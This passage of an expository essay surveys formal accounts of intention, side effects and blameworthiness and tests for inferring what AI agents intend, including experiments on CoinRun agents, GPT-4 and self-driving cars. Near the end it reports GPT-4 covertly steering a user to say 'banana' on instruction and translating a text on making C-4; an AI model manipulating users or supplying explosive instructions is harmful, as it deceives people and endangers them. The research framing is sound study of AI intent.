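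Their model contains only one decision, though choosing a policy for a whole series of actions can count as one. But this treats the agent as committed to the whole series from the start and leaves out the reconsidering that concerned Bratman. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the older definition to games, in which several agents may each make several decisions. In one of its examples, a robot patrols when it sees another robot moving quickly. This obstructs the other robot, but the patrolling robot doesn't intend the obstruction, because it is only trying to affect its own payoff. Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the structure of the game. This assumption suits a designer or an arbiter looking at the system from outside. It suits an agent like the nervous driver less well, since what he intended depended on his not knowing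 who the pedestrian was.

Checking that a set is the smallest one can also take a lot of work. A model with 20 outcome variables has more than a million sets of them, and for each candidate we have to rule out all the smaller sets inside it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem belongs to a class that computer scientists consider harder than the NP-complete problems. They expect it to be manageable in practice, because agents usually act for only a few reasons. If no agent has more than three, the same 20 variables give 1,350 sets to check. Ward and colleagues' definition adds a choice of settings for every variable, which makes the search larger.

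Researchers have not settled on either definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, says that reaching a consensus on a formal definition of intention is an open problem, and notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt "the road to hell". The thesis defines intention for agents that make a series of decisions by analogy with the belief-desire-intention systems described earlier.

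*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) models intention without utilities or counterfactuals. It treats an intention as a solution to a problem about what to do, and the problem divides the possible worlds according to the solutions the agent is considering. The agent can intend only what is defined on that division. If Bob's problem concerns only whether he gets the money, the fate of Alice's car isn't part of it, so he can't intend to destroy the car even if burning the garage makes that certain. In this logic, an agent who intends one thing need not intend everything that follows from it, although she still intends anything logically equivalent to it. This gives a simple account of side effects that the agent never thought about. It helps less with Bob as Ward and colleagues describe him, because he knew about the car. If he weighed its loss when deciding, its fate is part of his problem,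 and the restriction no longer prevents him from intending to destroy it.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of systems, although it wasn't developed for that purpose. In this use, an outcome counts as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. The paper also describes the definition as behavioural rather than mentalistic, which doesn't fit the subjective version, since that version depends on the agent's own beliefs and utilities. Moving the test from a policy to an architecture also changes whose reasons we are examining. If engineers would have built a recommender differently had users been certain to watch anyway, then the engineers intended to keep users watching. To find out whether the recommender intends it too, we have to ask what the recommender would do if users were certain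 to watch.

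## What is an agent answerable for beyond what it intended?

When Bob burned down his garage for the insurance money, he knew that the fire would also destroy Alice's car. On the counterfactual definition, he didn't intend to destroy the car, but Alice would still expect him to pay for it. Most people hold an agent answerable for some side effects that it foresaw and for some that it should have foreseen. Moral philosophers, courts and computer scientists disagree about how much the lack of intent matters.

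### The doctrine of double effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state it, an action with both good and bad effects is morally permissible if the agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones, either as an end or as a means, and if the good effects outweigh the bad.

An agent who diverts the runaway trolley from five people towards one man meets all these conditions. She doesn't want the man dead, his death does nothing to help the five, and five lives outweigh one. Most people agree that she may pull the lever. In the loop version, the trolley stops only because it hits the man, so hitting him is her means of saving the five. The doctrine therefore forbids her to pull the lever, although the same number of people live and die. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in this version.

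If the collision and the death are separate variables, the counterfactual definition implies that she intends the collision but not the death. This doesn't excuse her, because being hit by a trolley is already a bad effect. But in other cases an agent might escape the doctrine by describing her means so narrowly that the harm becomes a side effect. A defender of the doctrine therefore has to say which effects are too close to the means to count as separate.

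The doctrine has more trouble with a variant in which the man on the ordinary side track is about to blow up ten other people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition then implies that an agent who pulls the lever intends to kill him as well as to save the five. If each death has a utility of −1, pulling the lever is worth −1 and leaving it alone is worth −15. Guaranteeing the man's death raises the value of leaving it alone only to −6, and guaranteeing that the five survive raises it only to −10, so it takes both guarantees to remove her reason to pull. It seems right that she intends his death, since it would now save the ten. But the doctrine as stated would then forbid her to save fifteen people, although it allowed her to save five in the ordinary case. Its defender has to add a separate principle that people may intentionally kill an attacker.

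The doctrine also doesn't fully describe what people think. In experiments by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, more participants judged pulling the lever permissible when more people were on the main track, which fits the condition about outweighing. But when only one person was on the main track, participants found pulling the lever more permissible if that person was the agent's brother than if he was a stranger. A brother's life doesn't outweigh a stranger's from an impartial point of view, so participants seem to have made some allowance for whom the agent cared about.

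### Four levels of fault

Criminal law is less lenient about side effects. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes the levels of fault that English and American courts distinguish. Suppose a lodger lives above Bob's garage and dies in the fire.

| Level | What the court asks | What Bob might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Was the death his aim, or a means to it? | He lit the fire to kill the lodger |
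| Oblique intent | Was it a virtually certain side effect, and did he know that? | He wanted only the money, but knew the lodger couldn't get out |
| Recklessness | Did he knowingly take an unreasonable risk? | He knew the lodger was sometimes in at that hour, and didn't check |
| Negligence | Did he overlook a risk that he should have noticed? | He never thought of the lodger, though the light was on |

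Killing someone with direct intent is murder, whereas killing someone recklessly is usually manslaughter. Civil courts handle most cases of negligence. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted in part, calls the top two levels of culpability purpose and knowledge.

Direct intent covers means as well as ends. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, however public-spirited his further aim was.

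R. A. Duff, whose conditions for acting with an intention Ashton and Franklin applied to the robot, proposed testing for direct intent by asking whether the agent would regard the action as a failure if the outcome didn't occur. In a standard example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. He directly intended to destroy the plane, because his plan would have failed if it had landed safely. But he would still have collected the money if everyone had somehow survived the explosion, so he didn't directly intend the passengers' deaths.

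In Duff's failure test, we imagine the action without the outcome, whereas in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's counterfactual definition, we imagine the outcome without the action. This makes Duff's test easier to use when someone has two reasons. Louis, who bombed a table to kill both Rufus and Sibella, would have considered the bombing at least a partial failure if either had survived, so we needn't look for a smallest set of outcomes. But when we apply the test to the bomber, we have to imagine the passengers surviving while keeping the explosion and the payout fixed, which is again an intervention. Otherwise, he would probably conclude from their survival that the bomb hadn't gone off, and he would be disappointed for that reason.

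The bomber lacks direct intent to kill, but if the law recognised only direct intent, anyone could excuse a killing by pointing to a further aim. Courts therefore also recognise oblique intent. The standard direction to English juries, from *R v Woollin*, allows them to infer intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realised this.

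This wording has an odd result if the bomb is unreliable. Suppose it has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. The deaths are then very unlikely, so the bomber doesn't count as intending them, although he directly intends to destroy the plane and knows that doing so would kill the people on it. The Law Commission has proposed asking instead what the agent knew would happen if he succeeded in his purpose. That seems a clear improvement, since a poor chance of success doesn't excuse direct intent either.

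Oblique intent does not depend on whether an action's good effects outweigh its bad ones. The agent who diverts the trolley knows that the man on the side track will die, so she obliquely intends his death even though the doctrine of double effect permits her action. Any legal excuse for her must rest on other grounds. The legal scholar J. C. Smith suggested one narrow exception, for people whose purpose is to avoid the outcome in question. His example is a father who throws his child from a burning building. The child will probably die from the fall but would certainly die in the fire, and it would be perverse to find that the father intended the death he was trying to prevent.

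Recklessness raises the different problem of how much risk is unreasonable. No single threshold will do, because a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone is far more serious than a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window. Ashton adds that small risks accumulate when a machine takes them repeatedly. If each decision carries a one in a thousand chance of harm, 5,000 independent decisions carry a chance of more than 99 per cent that at least one will cause harm. Each decision looks at worst reckless, but harm to somebody is a virtually certain side effect of deploying the machine, and whoever deploys it may know this. Whether this counts as oblique intent depends on whether we treat the single decision or the deployment as the action.

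### Intent in algorithms

Ashton wants a definition of intent that a court could apply to a program that learns its own behaviour, because such a program may, without being instructed to, do something that would be a crime if a person did it. He first lists ten conditions that must hold before it makes sense to ask about intent. Among other things, the system must be able to choose actions that change the world around it, predict their outcomes with a causal model of its own, plan, and prefer some states of the world to others. A court also needs an accepted model of the world, so that it can compare the system's predictions with those it should have made.

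He then sets twelve requirements for the definition itself, which come to this:

- The agent could have acted otherwise, and did act. Planning or wishing isn't enough.
- The agent could be aware of the outcome and foresaw that the action might cause it.
- An intended outcome must be foreseeable but need not be likely.
- Whoever intends an end also intends the necessary means.
- A side effect that is extremely likely can be obliquely intended.
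- Foresight and causation are judged from the agent's point of view.
- Intent is judged as of the time of the action, and doesn't depend on success.
- Intending a future outcome requires a commitment to act.

Most of these requirements agree with the philosophical accounts, but the one about side effects does not, because it implies that the dental patient obliquely intends her pain.

Ashton's definition of direct intent is harder to defend. Besides choice and foresight, it requires the outcome to have been the agent's aim, but this aim can be "implicit", which means only that some alternative action was less likely to cause the outcome. Leaving the bomb at home would have been less likely to kill the passengers, so by this definition the bomber directly intended to kill them, and the category of oblique intent becomes redundant. It also implies that someone who drives to work directly intends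 to have a crash, because staying at home would have been safer. Ashton replies that courts can't see inside a defendant's head and have to infer his aim from what he did. This is true, but it shows only that choosing a more dangerous action is evidence of an aim, not that it is the same as having one.

His formal treatment of oblique intent, in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent*, avoids this mistake because it starts from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of an intended outcome. Suppose that an agent does *a* intending some outcome. A side effect involving other variables is obliquely intended if either of these probabilities exceeds a threshold C, such as 0.95:

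```
(a)  Pr(side effect, if she does a)
(b)  Pr(side effect, if she does a and
        the intended outcome occurs)
```

Clause (b) expresses the Law Commission's proposal. With the unreliable bomb, the probability of the deaths is 0.015 under (a) but 1 under (b), so the bomber obliquely intends them. Neither clause mentions what the agent wants. A court can often apply (a) without identifying the agent's aim, as long as it knows the agent had an aim other than the side effect.

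The definition also handles part of Smith's example, because it requires the side effect to involve different variables from the intended outcome. If one variable represents whether the child lives, and the father intends it to take the value "lives", he can't obliquely intend the value "dies". But if he expects the child to survive with broken legs, and injury is a separate variable, the definition counts the broken legs as obliquely intended.

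The definition is too broad in another way. The plane owner would otherwise have gone shopping, so not going shopping counts as obliquely intended, which Ashton concedes is slightly strange. Read literally, the definition also includes the sunset that evening, since it is also virtually certain if he plants the bomb. Ashton's less formal definition excludes the sunset because it requires the action to cause the side effect. To do the same, the formal definition would need to compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

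### Degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make this comparison the basis of a separate measure, which they call the degree of blameworthiness. It depends on how much more likely the agent's action made the outcome, and on what it would have cost to do something else. For an action *a*, an alternative *b* and a bad outcome:

```
difference(a, b) = Pr(outcome if a) − Pr(outcome if b),
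                   or 0 if that is negative

                              N − extra cost of b
blame(a, b) = difference(a, b) × -------------------

N
```

The extra cost of *b* is its expected cost minus that of *a*, or 0 if *b* is no more costly. N is larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes the extra cost matter less. The degree of blameworthiness of *a* is the highest value of blame(a, b) across all alternatives *b*.

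In their example, six people are in danger. If the agent doesn't pull a lever, all six will die. If he pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. Suppose he leaves the lever alone, though pulling it would have been no greater burden to him. His degree of blameworthiness for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For each of the other five it is 1 − 1 = 0, because they would have died whatever he did. He is blameworthy for an outcome only if another available action would have made that particular outcome less likely.

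Suppose that the lever is red hot, and that burning his hand has a cost of 40. With N = 100, his degree of blameworthiness for the sixth death falls to 0.8 × 60/100 = 0.48. If Bob can save Tom only by giving up his own life, the difference is 1, but the extra cost may be 99, so Bob's degree of blameworthiness for Tom's death would be 0.01. These results depend heavily on N. With N = 1,000, the man at the lever would have a degree of 0.768, and Bob about 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N depends on the situation and is somewhat subjective, so the formula makes the judgement about cost explicit but still requires someone to choose N.

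Intention plays no part in the measure. An agent who diverts the trolley in the ordinary case, saving five people, has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the man's death if leaving the lever alone would have been no greater burden on her than pulling it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that many people would rather call her responsible than blameworthy. They treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as three components of moral responsibility, but leave open how to combine them.

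A famous example by Harry Frankfurt shows why one number can't measure both an agent's guilt and how much the outcome depended on the agent. Black wants Smith dead and is waiting to see whether Jones will poison him. If Jones doesn't, Black will persuade Jones to shoot Smith instead. Jones knows nothing of this and poisons Smith. If Black would have had a 0.9 chance of succeeding, the poisoning raised the probability of Smith's death by only 0.1. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0, although he intended to kill Smith and did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. It is fine as a measure of how much depended on Jones, but hard to accept as a measure of his guilt.

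### Whose probabilities?

The zero also depends on including Black's plans in the calculation. Jones didn't know that Black existed, so as far as he knew, Smith's death depended entirely on the poisoning, and the degree is 1. The formula works with whatever probabilities we supply, so we have to decide whose to use.

It often seems right to judge blame by the agent's own probabilities, but not if the agent is at fault for having them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who believes that a drug is harmless. He was sent literature about its danger to patients with a certain heart condition but was too lazy to read it, and one of those patients dies. If he thought that the drug added nothing to the risk of death, his degree of blameworthiness is 0 by his own probabilities. If the literature put the added risk at 0.3, and a safe drug was available at the same price, his degree of blameworthiness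 is 0.3 by the probabilities he ought to have had. A drunk driver who feels perfectly safe is a similar case.

This choice resembles the legal boundary between recklessness, where a person knows about the risk, and negligence, where he should have known. For the higher levels of fault, English law requires that the defendant actually foresaw the result. In *DPP v Smith* (1960), the House of Lords held that someone intends the natural consequences of his action, as a reasonable person would judge them, but the law soon abandoned this rule because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. The probabilities an agent ought to have had can therefore be used to measure his blameworthiness but not to decide what he intended, since the lazy doctor could then count as intending a death he never considered.

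### Outcomes with many contributors

Using reasonable probabilities doesn't help when many people each do a little harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die.

One man's overfishing matters only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish. Even if each of the 99 were as likely to hold back as not, the probability of this would be less than three in a billion billion. Each man's degree of blameworthiness is therefore practically 0, even though the fishermen together destroyed the lake. Nor can we say that he ought to have believed something else, because he expected exactly what happened.

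Hana Chockler and Halpern had earlier proposed a way to measure how responsibility spreads through a group. They count how many other people would have to act differently before one person's action became decisive. If that number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k). When a committee votes 6 to 5, each of the six is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When it votes 11 to 0, five others would have to switch first, so each has a degree of 1/6. If all 100 fishermen overfish, 90 others would have to stop before one man became decisive, so his degree is 1/91.

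These degrees don't divide a fixed amount of responsibility. The six voters' degrees add up to 6, and the eleven voters' add up to 11/6. The degrees also don't reflect the cost of acting differently. Friedenberg and Halpern instead work out how blameworthy the group is, then divide that blameworthiness among its members. They compare what the group did with what it could have brought about by coordinating, and account for the cost of coordination. The fishermen are very blameworthy as a group if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, but hardly blameworthy if no two of them speak the same language.

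They divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, which economists use to share out gains or costs. It is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's blame; renaming people doesn't change their shares; and if a person adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, their share is at least as large in the first. Each person's share is the average amount they raise the group's blameworthiness by joining it, taken over every order in which people could join one at a time.

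Suppose only three people fish a pond. Ann takes two tonnes, Ben and Cal take one each, and the fish die if the total is three or more. None of them would lose anything by holding back. Ann could have saved the fish by holding back alone, but without her, Ben and Cal would both have had to hold back. The three could join a group of people holding back in any of six orders. In four of them, the group first becomes able to save the fish when Ann joins, in one when Ben joins and in one when Cal joins. Ann's share of the blame is therefore 4/6, and Ben and Cal get 1/6 each. By the same method, 100 identical fishermen with a group blameworthiness of 0.9 would get 0.009 each.

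When members of a group can persuade one another, one member's share of the blame can rise even as the group's blame falls. Friedenberg and Halpern consider a committee of seven that rejects a good bill, which needed four votes to pass. One member, who voted no, thought that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that each person who joined in applying pressure would raise everyone's chance by five percentage points. Her degree of blameworthiness is 0.073, and the group's is 0.390. If she had thought the pressure would raise it by only three points, the group's degree would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise to 0.079 because more would depend on her own vote. Even a member with the original beliefs who voted yes has a degree of 0.022, because she could have done more to persuade the others.

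The philosopher David Cooper would reject the condition that the shares add up. He argued that a group can be to blame without its members having definite shares, just as the taste of a stew comes from how its ingredients combine. Courts don't always divide responsibility either. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of those at fault. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that courts have aims besides measuring blame, such as making sure the victim is paid, and that whoever pays may then try to recover some of the money from the others.

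Another approach is to judge whether each person was responsible, without measuring how much depended on them. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2012) hold someone responsible for an outcome if he intended his action, the action was a cause, and he had an acceptable alternative that was more likely to avoid the outcome. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise the last condition as having no such alternative, which must be a slip, since it would excuse those who could have done better.) They count an action as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Any ten overfishing fishermen are sufficient to kill the fish, and each is necessary to his ten, so every fisherman was a cause. Holding back would have made the fish only very slightly more likely to survive, but on this view each man is still responsible.

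For Beckers (2023), too, responsibility requires that the action caused the outcome and that the agent was aware, in some form, of its possible moral consequences. In an earlier version that Ashton quotes, the second condition is instead that the agent had an option that made it less likely to be responsible for the outcome. This version fits the lake example well. A fisherman who doesn't overfish isn't one of the causes, so he can't be responsible for the loss of the fish even if they all die. One who overfishes has therefore given up a sure way to avoid responsibility.

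The main question is whether agents are answerable for taking part in a harm or only for making it more likely. If only for making it more likely, a fisherman who correctly expects the harm to happen anyway has almost nothing to answer for. That seems too lenient, and both Beckers's condition and the division of group blame avoid it. Only the division of group blame tells us how much to ask of each person, but it requires knowing what the group could have organised and how great a burden that would have been.

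### How people judge

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions, an agent can be blameworthy for a bad outcome it didn't intend, but it earns praise for a good outcome only if it intended that outcome. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe found a similar asymmetry in how people use the word "intentionally".

Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment suffers. The other story is the same except that the programme is expected to help the environment, and it does. Of those who read the first story,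 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read the second said that he did not help it intentionally.

The two stories differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad. In both, his attitude is the same and he foresees the effect on the environment. The failure test also gives the same result, since he would not have regarded the programme as a failure if it had left the environment alone.

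Knobe concluded that judgements of good and bad are part of how people ordinarily apply the concept of intentional action. Others think that people want to blame the chairman and say "intentionally" to justify blaming him, which would make the effect a bias. A third explanation is that people say "not intentionally" to excuse someone, so they avoid saying it about the chairman because they don't want to suggest that he has an excuse. Richard Holton suggested that the asymmetry concerns norms. On his view, knowingly breaking a norm is enough to break it intentionally, but someone conforms to a norm intentionally only if he is guided by it. Responses to a later story of Knobe's support Holton's view. A businessman in Nazi Germany knows that a profitable change will violate a law meant to help the authorities round people up, and doesn't care. Most people said that he violated the law intentionally,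 though few would blame him for it.

The effect is much weaker when people are asked whether it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment. This fits the distinction between doing something intentionally and the intention with which one acts. The same distinction divided Anscombe's readers over the hired man at the pump. Moral judgement, or at least a judgement about norms, helps determine whether people call a side effect intentional, but it has less influence on what they think the agent was aiming at.

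What people think an agent intended also affects how responsible they hold him. Fiery Cushman (2008) found that judgements of how wrong an action was depend largely on the agent's state of mind, while judgements about punishment also depend on what the action caused. Sarah Wu, Shruti Sridhar and Tobias Gerstenberg modelled both factors in *A Computational Model of Responsibility Judgments from Counterfactual Simulations and Intention Inferences* (2023). Their participants watched animations of characters who could affect whether others reached their goals. The model simulates what would have happened if a character had acted differently, and infers what the character intended from its movements. The two together predicted judgements of responsibility better than either alone.

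These findings matter for English courts because judges there avoid defining intent for juries. Lord Bridge said they should leave it to "the jury's good sense". If jurors use "intentionally" as Knobe's participants did, the harm a defendant caused may influence their finding on intent before they consider how much he is to blame.

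## Can an observer infer intentions from behaviour?

An engineer trying to work out what a trained program intended has little advantage over a juror trying to work out what a defendant intended. She can read every number in the program, but none is labelled as a belief or a utility, and the subjective definition of intention requires both. Several researchers have therefore proposed tests that use only behaviour. Some require the observer to change the agent's situation and see how it responds. Others require the agent's complete policy, or a long record of its surroundings and actions.

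### Fixing an outcome

Under the subjective definition, Alice's beliefs and utilities determine whether she would still water her plants if they were certain to grow anyway. Ward and colleagues also turn this question into an experiment, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes.

They represent an agent as a function that takes a causal model, with or without interventions, and returns the policy the agent would follow in it. Their definition of behavioural intention is then:

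Let p be the agent's actual policy, and suppose that, in some settings, some outcomes are guaranteed to take the values they would have under p.

The agent behaviourally intends those outcomes if:

(a) it now follows a different policy
(b) guaranteeing fewer outcomes, or guaranteeing them
    in fewer settings, would not have changed its policy
```

The observer doesn't need to know the agent's utilities. She doesn't need to know its beliefs either, because the model now represents the world as it is.

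Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning it maximises expected utility under every intervention. It must also prefer its policy to an alternative only when the policy is strictly better, so it chooses the alternative in a tie.

To prove this, suppose first that a guarantee makes the agent switch from policy p to policy q. The guarantee fixes outcomes at the values p already gave them, so p is worth the same as before. An optimal agent would switch only if q were now at least as good as p, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, suppose that the guarantee would make q at least as good as p. An optimal agent switches to q if it is better, and the condition about ties makes the agent switch if they are equal.

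That condition matters for the recommender that shows addictive videos. If users were guaranteed to watch whatever appeared, every video would earn the program 1, so it could keep showing addictive videos and still be optimal. The test would find no intention to keep users watching, although that was the program's only reason for choosing addictive videos. Bob is easier to test because the fire destroys his garage. The test is therefore most reliable when the action also harms the agent.

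Robust optimality is a stronger assumption, since it covers situations the agent has never met. The robot that learned to turn left towards its charger has a fixed policy, so it would probably turn left even if we guaranteed it a full battery, and the test would find no intention to reach the charger. Ashton and Franklin would disagree, because they attribute intentions to such robots based on their training. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition can also be too broad, because it may ascribe intentions to anything that adapts to interventions. They consider it more appropriate for systems that are better described as maximising utility.

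### The coin, the ambulance and the explosive

Ward and colleagues apply the definition to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent ignored it and ran to the end.

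One agent was trained on ordinary levels and another with coins in many different places. On an ordinary level, both run to the right and collect the coin, so an observer who never moved the coin could not tell them apart. Putting the coin directly in front of an agent practically guarantees that it gets the coin. The first agent still travels to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for going there. The second no longer heads for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

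The first result is limited because Ward and colleagues could not check every combination of outcomes. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would also keep running after someone gave it the coin. It would stop only if both were guaranteed, just as Louis, who bombed a table to kill two people, would stop only if both deaths were guaranteed. The experiment therefore shows that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour.

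Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They intervened by adding a sentence to the prompt stating that an outcome had already occurred. In one prompt, a user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin unless he was allergic to it. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

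In another demonstration, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that a banana was a good choice. If the question mentioned an apple, it hinted again. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana". This fits the claim that the definition covers means as well as ends.

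The banana experiment is more convincing than the ambulance one because it includes a comparison with an apple, which shows that GPT-4 didn't change course merely because the user had named a fruit. The ambulance prompt has no such comparison. A sentence saying that a neighbour was on his way would have shown whether any news of help changes the advice. Ward and colleagues show one reply to each prompt and count any difference in meaning as a change of policy, though they note that replies can depend on small details of wording. These examples illustrate how to use the definition on a model of that time, but they don't measure how often the definition gives the right answer.

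Applied naively, the definition gives the wrong result in one of the paper's own examples. A user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text containing instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did so. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the behaviour, so the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended him to know how to make the explosive.

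Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, just as the nervous driver didn't recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. In that case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, and the added sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case the teaching may have been intentional.

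The added sentence both names the explosive, C-4, and says that the user already knows how to make it. An observer could separate these by adding a sentence that only names C-4. If GPT-4 also refused then, the refusal would not be evidence about whether it wanted the user to know. All interventions of this type have a further limitation, because a sentence in a prompt only asserts an outcome, whereas an intervention in a causal model makes it certain. A language model may have reason to doubt what a user says about explosives.

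### How close to the maximum?

It is often too late for an experiment of this kind. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which investigators want to know whether a self-driving car hit a pedestrian intentionally. The paper assumes that they have the car's complete policy and an accurate model of the street.

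The model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the street, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A program called a probabilistic model checker uses it to compute three probabilities of a collision from a given state. The first two are the lowest and highest that any policy in the reference set could achieve, and the other is the probability under the car's own policy. Two measures follow:

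```
scope of agency     = highest − lowest

                      car's own − lowest
intention quotient  = ------------------
                       highest − lowest
```

Suppose the lowest probability of hitting the pedestrian is 0.1, the highest is 0.9, and the probability under the car's own policy is 0.7. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. The car's probability of hitting the pedestrian is therefore three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest.

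Suppose the road is so icy that the lowest probability is 0.50, the highest is 0.52 and the car's own is 0.515. The quotient is again 0.75, but the scope is only 0.02. If the car's own probability had been 0.505, one percentage point lower, the quotient would have been 0.25. A slight error in the sensors or in the model of the street could easily account for that difference, so the quotient is weak evidence when the car could hardly affect the outcome.

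Cano Córdoba and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a sequence of moments by averaging the quotients, weighting each by its scope. If the car has a quotient of 0.75 when the scope is 0.8, and a quotient of 0 a moment later when the scope is 0.02, the weighted average is 0.6/0.82 = 0.73, so braking when it is too late to matter barely lowers the score. But the average scope is 0.41, so the investigators might still want more evidence.

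When one sequence of events is inconclusive, Cano Córdoba and colleagues examine similar scenarios. In their case study, a car on a slippery road hits a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked truck. They required an average scope of at least 0.5 to draw any conclusion. Above that threshold, a quotient of 0.75 or more counted as evidence of intentional behaviour, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The original sequence had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18, so they could not draw a conclusion. They then varied how slippery the road was, whether the truck blocked the view and how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of cars. Adding 20 such scenarios to the original raised the average quotient to 0.84 and the average scope to 0.50, just enough to conclude that there was evidence the car intended to hit the pedestrian.

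They compared three driving policies in this way:

| Policy | Sequences examined | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

In *Towards Responsible AI*, the thesis that develops this method, Filip Cano Córdoba designed policy 1 to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it can, policy 2 to ignore the pedestrian, and policy 3 to be cautious. The method recovered the differences he had built in, which is encouraging, but he also wrote the collision sequence by hand. The thesis says that a proper validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of the same drivers.

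The verdicts also depend on the investigators' choices. For example, they exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. If they allowed a car that never moved, the lowest probability of a collision might fall, which would raise the quotient of most cars that do move. The thesis describes its thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary, and suggests adjusting them to the standard of proof, since a criminal conviction requires stronger evidence than a civil claim.

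A more serious problem is that the quotient can't by itself distinguish an aim from a side effect. If the conspirator and the hired man at the pump are right about the poison, the probability of the deaths is 0.9 when either man pumps and 0 when he stays home. Each man has an intention quotient of 1 for the deaths, with a scope of 0.9, although only the conspirator wants anyone to die. Adding scenarios would help only if they offered another way to earn the wage. If each man could also pump from a clean source for the same pay, the conspirator would still choose the poisoned one, but the hired man would have no reason to prefer it.

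The case study works because its scenarios include this kind of choice. A driver who wants to hit the pedestrian waits for him to become vulnerable, while a reckless driver ignores where he is. The thesis suggests that a middling quotient can therefore indicate recklessness or negligence. But it also explains that an agent that intends an outcome may score below the maximum because its training ended too early, it is balancing several goals, or it learned in a slightly different environment. A middling quotient could therefore come from a reckless driver or from one who intends to hit the pedestrian.

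The method also does not use the agent's beliefs. *Towards Responsible AI* describes a car that misreads speed limit signs of 30 km/h as 80 and accelerates to 80. By this method, the car shows evidence of intending to speed in slow areas, although it is trying to drive at the limit. The thesis argues that the behaviour is systematic and, for other road users, equivalent to intentional speeding. That is a good reason to take the car off the road but a poor reason to say that it intended to speed, especially when the stated purpose is to distinguish intentional harm from negligent design. Making the signs easier to read would distinguish the two cases, because only the misreading car would slow down.

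The thesis also uses the quotient to define commitment. An agent shows commitment to a goal if, from some point in the sequence onwards, its quotient stays above a chosen threshold, ignoring times when the goal is almost certain or almost out of reach. These exceptions correspond to Cohen and Levesque's rule about dropping goals, but the investigators' model, rather than the agent's beliefs, determines what is still possible.

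### Has somebody turned on the heater?

Sometimes an observer doesn't know whether an agent exists, and has neither its policy nor any contact with it. In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) start from records of a system whose causal structure is known. They ask whether an agent has interfered with the system and, if so, for what purpose.

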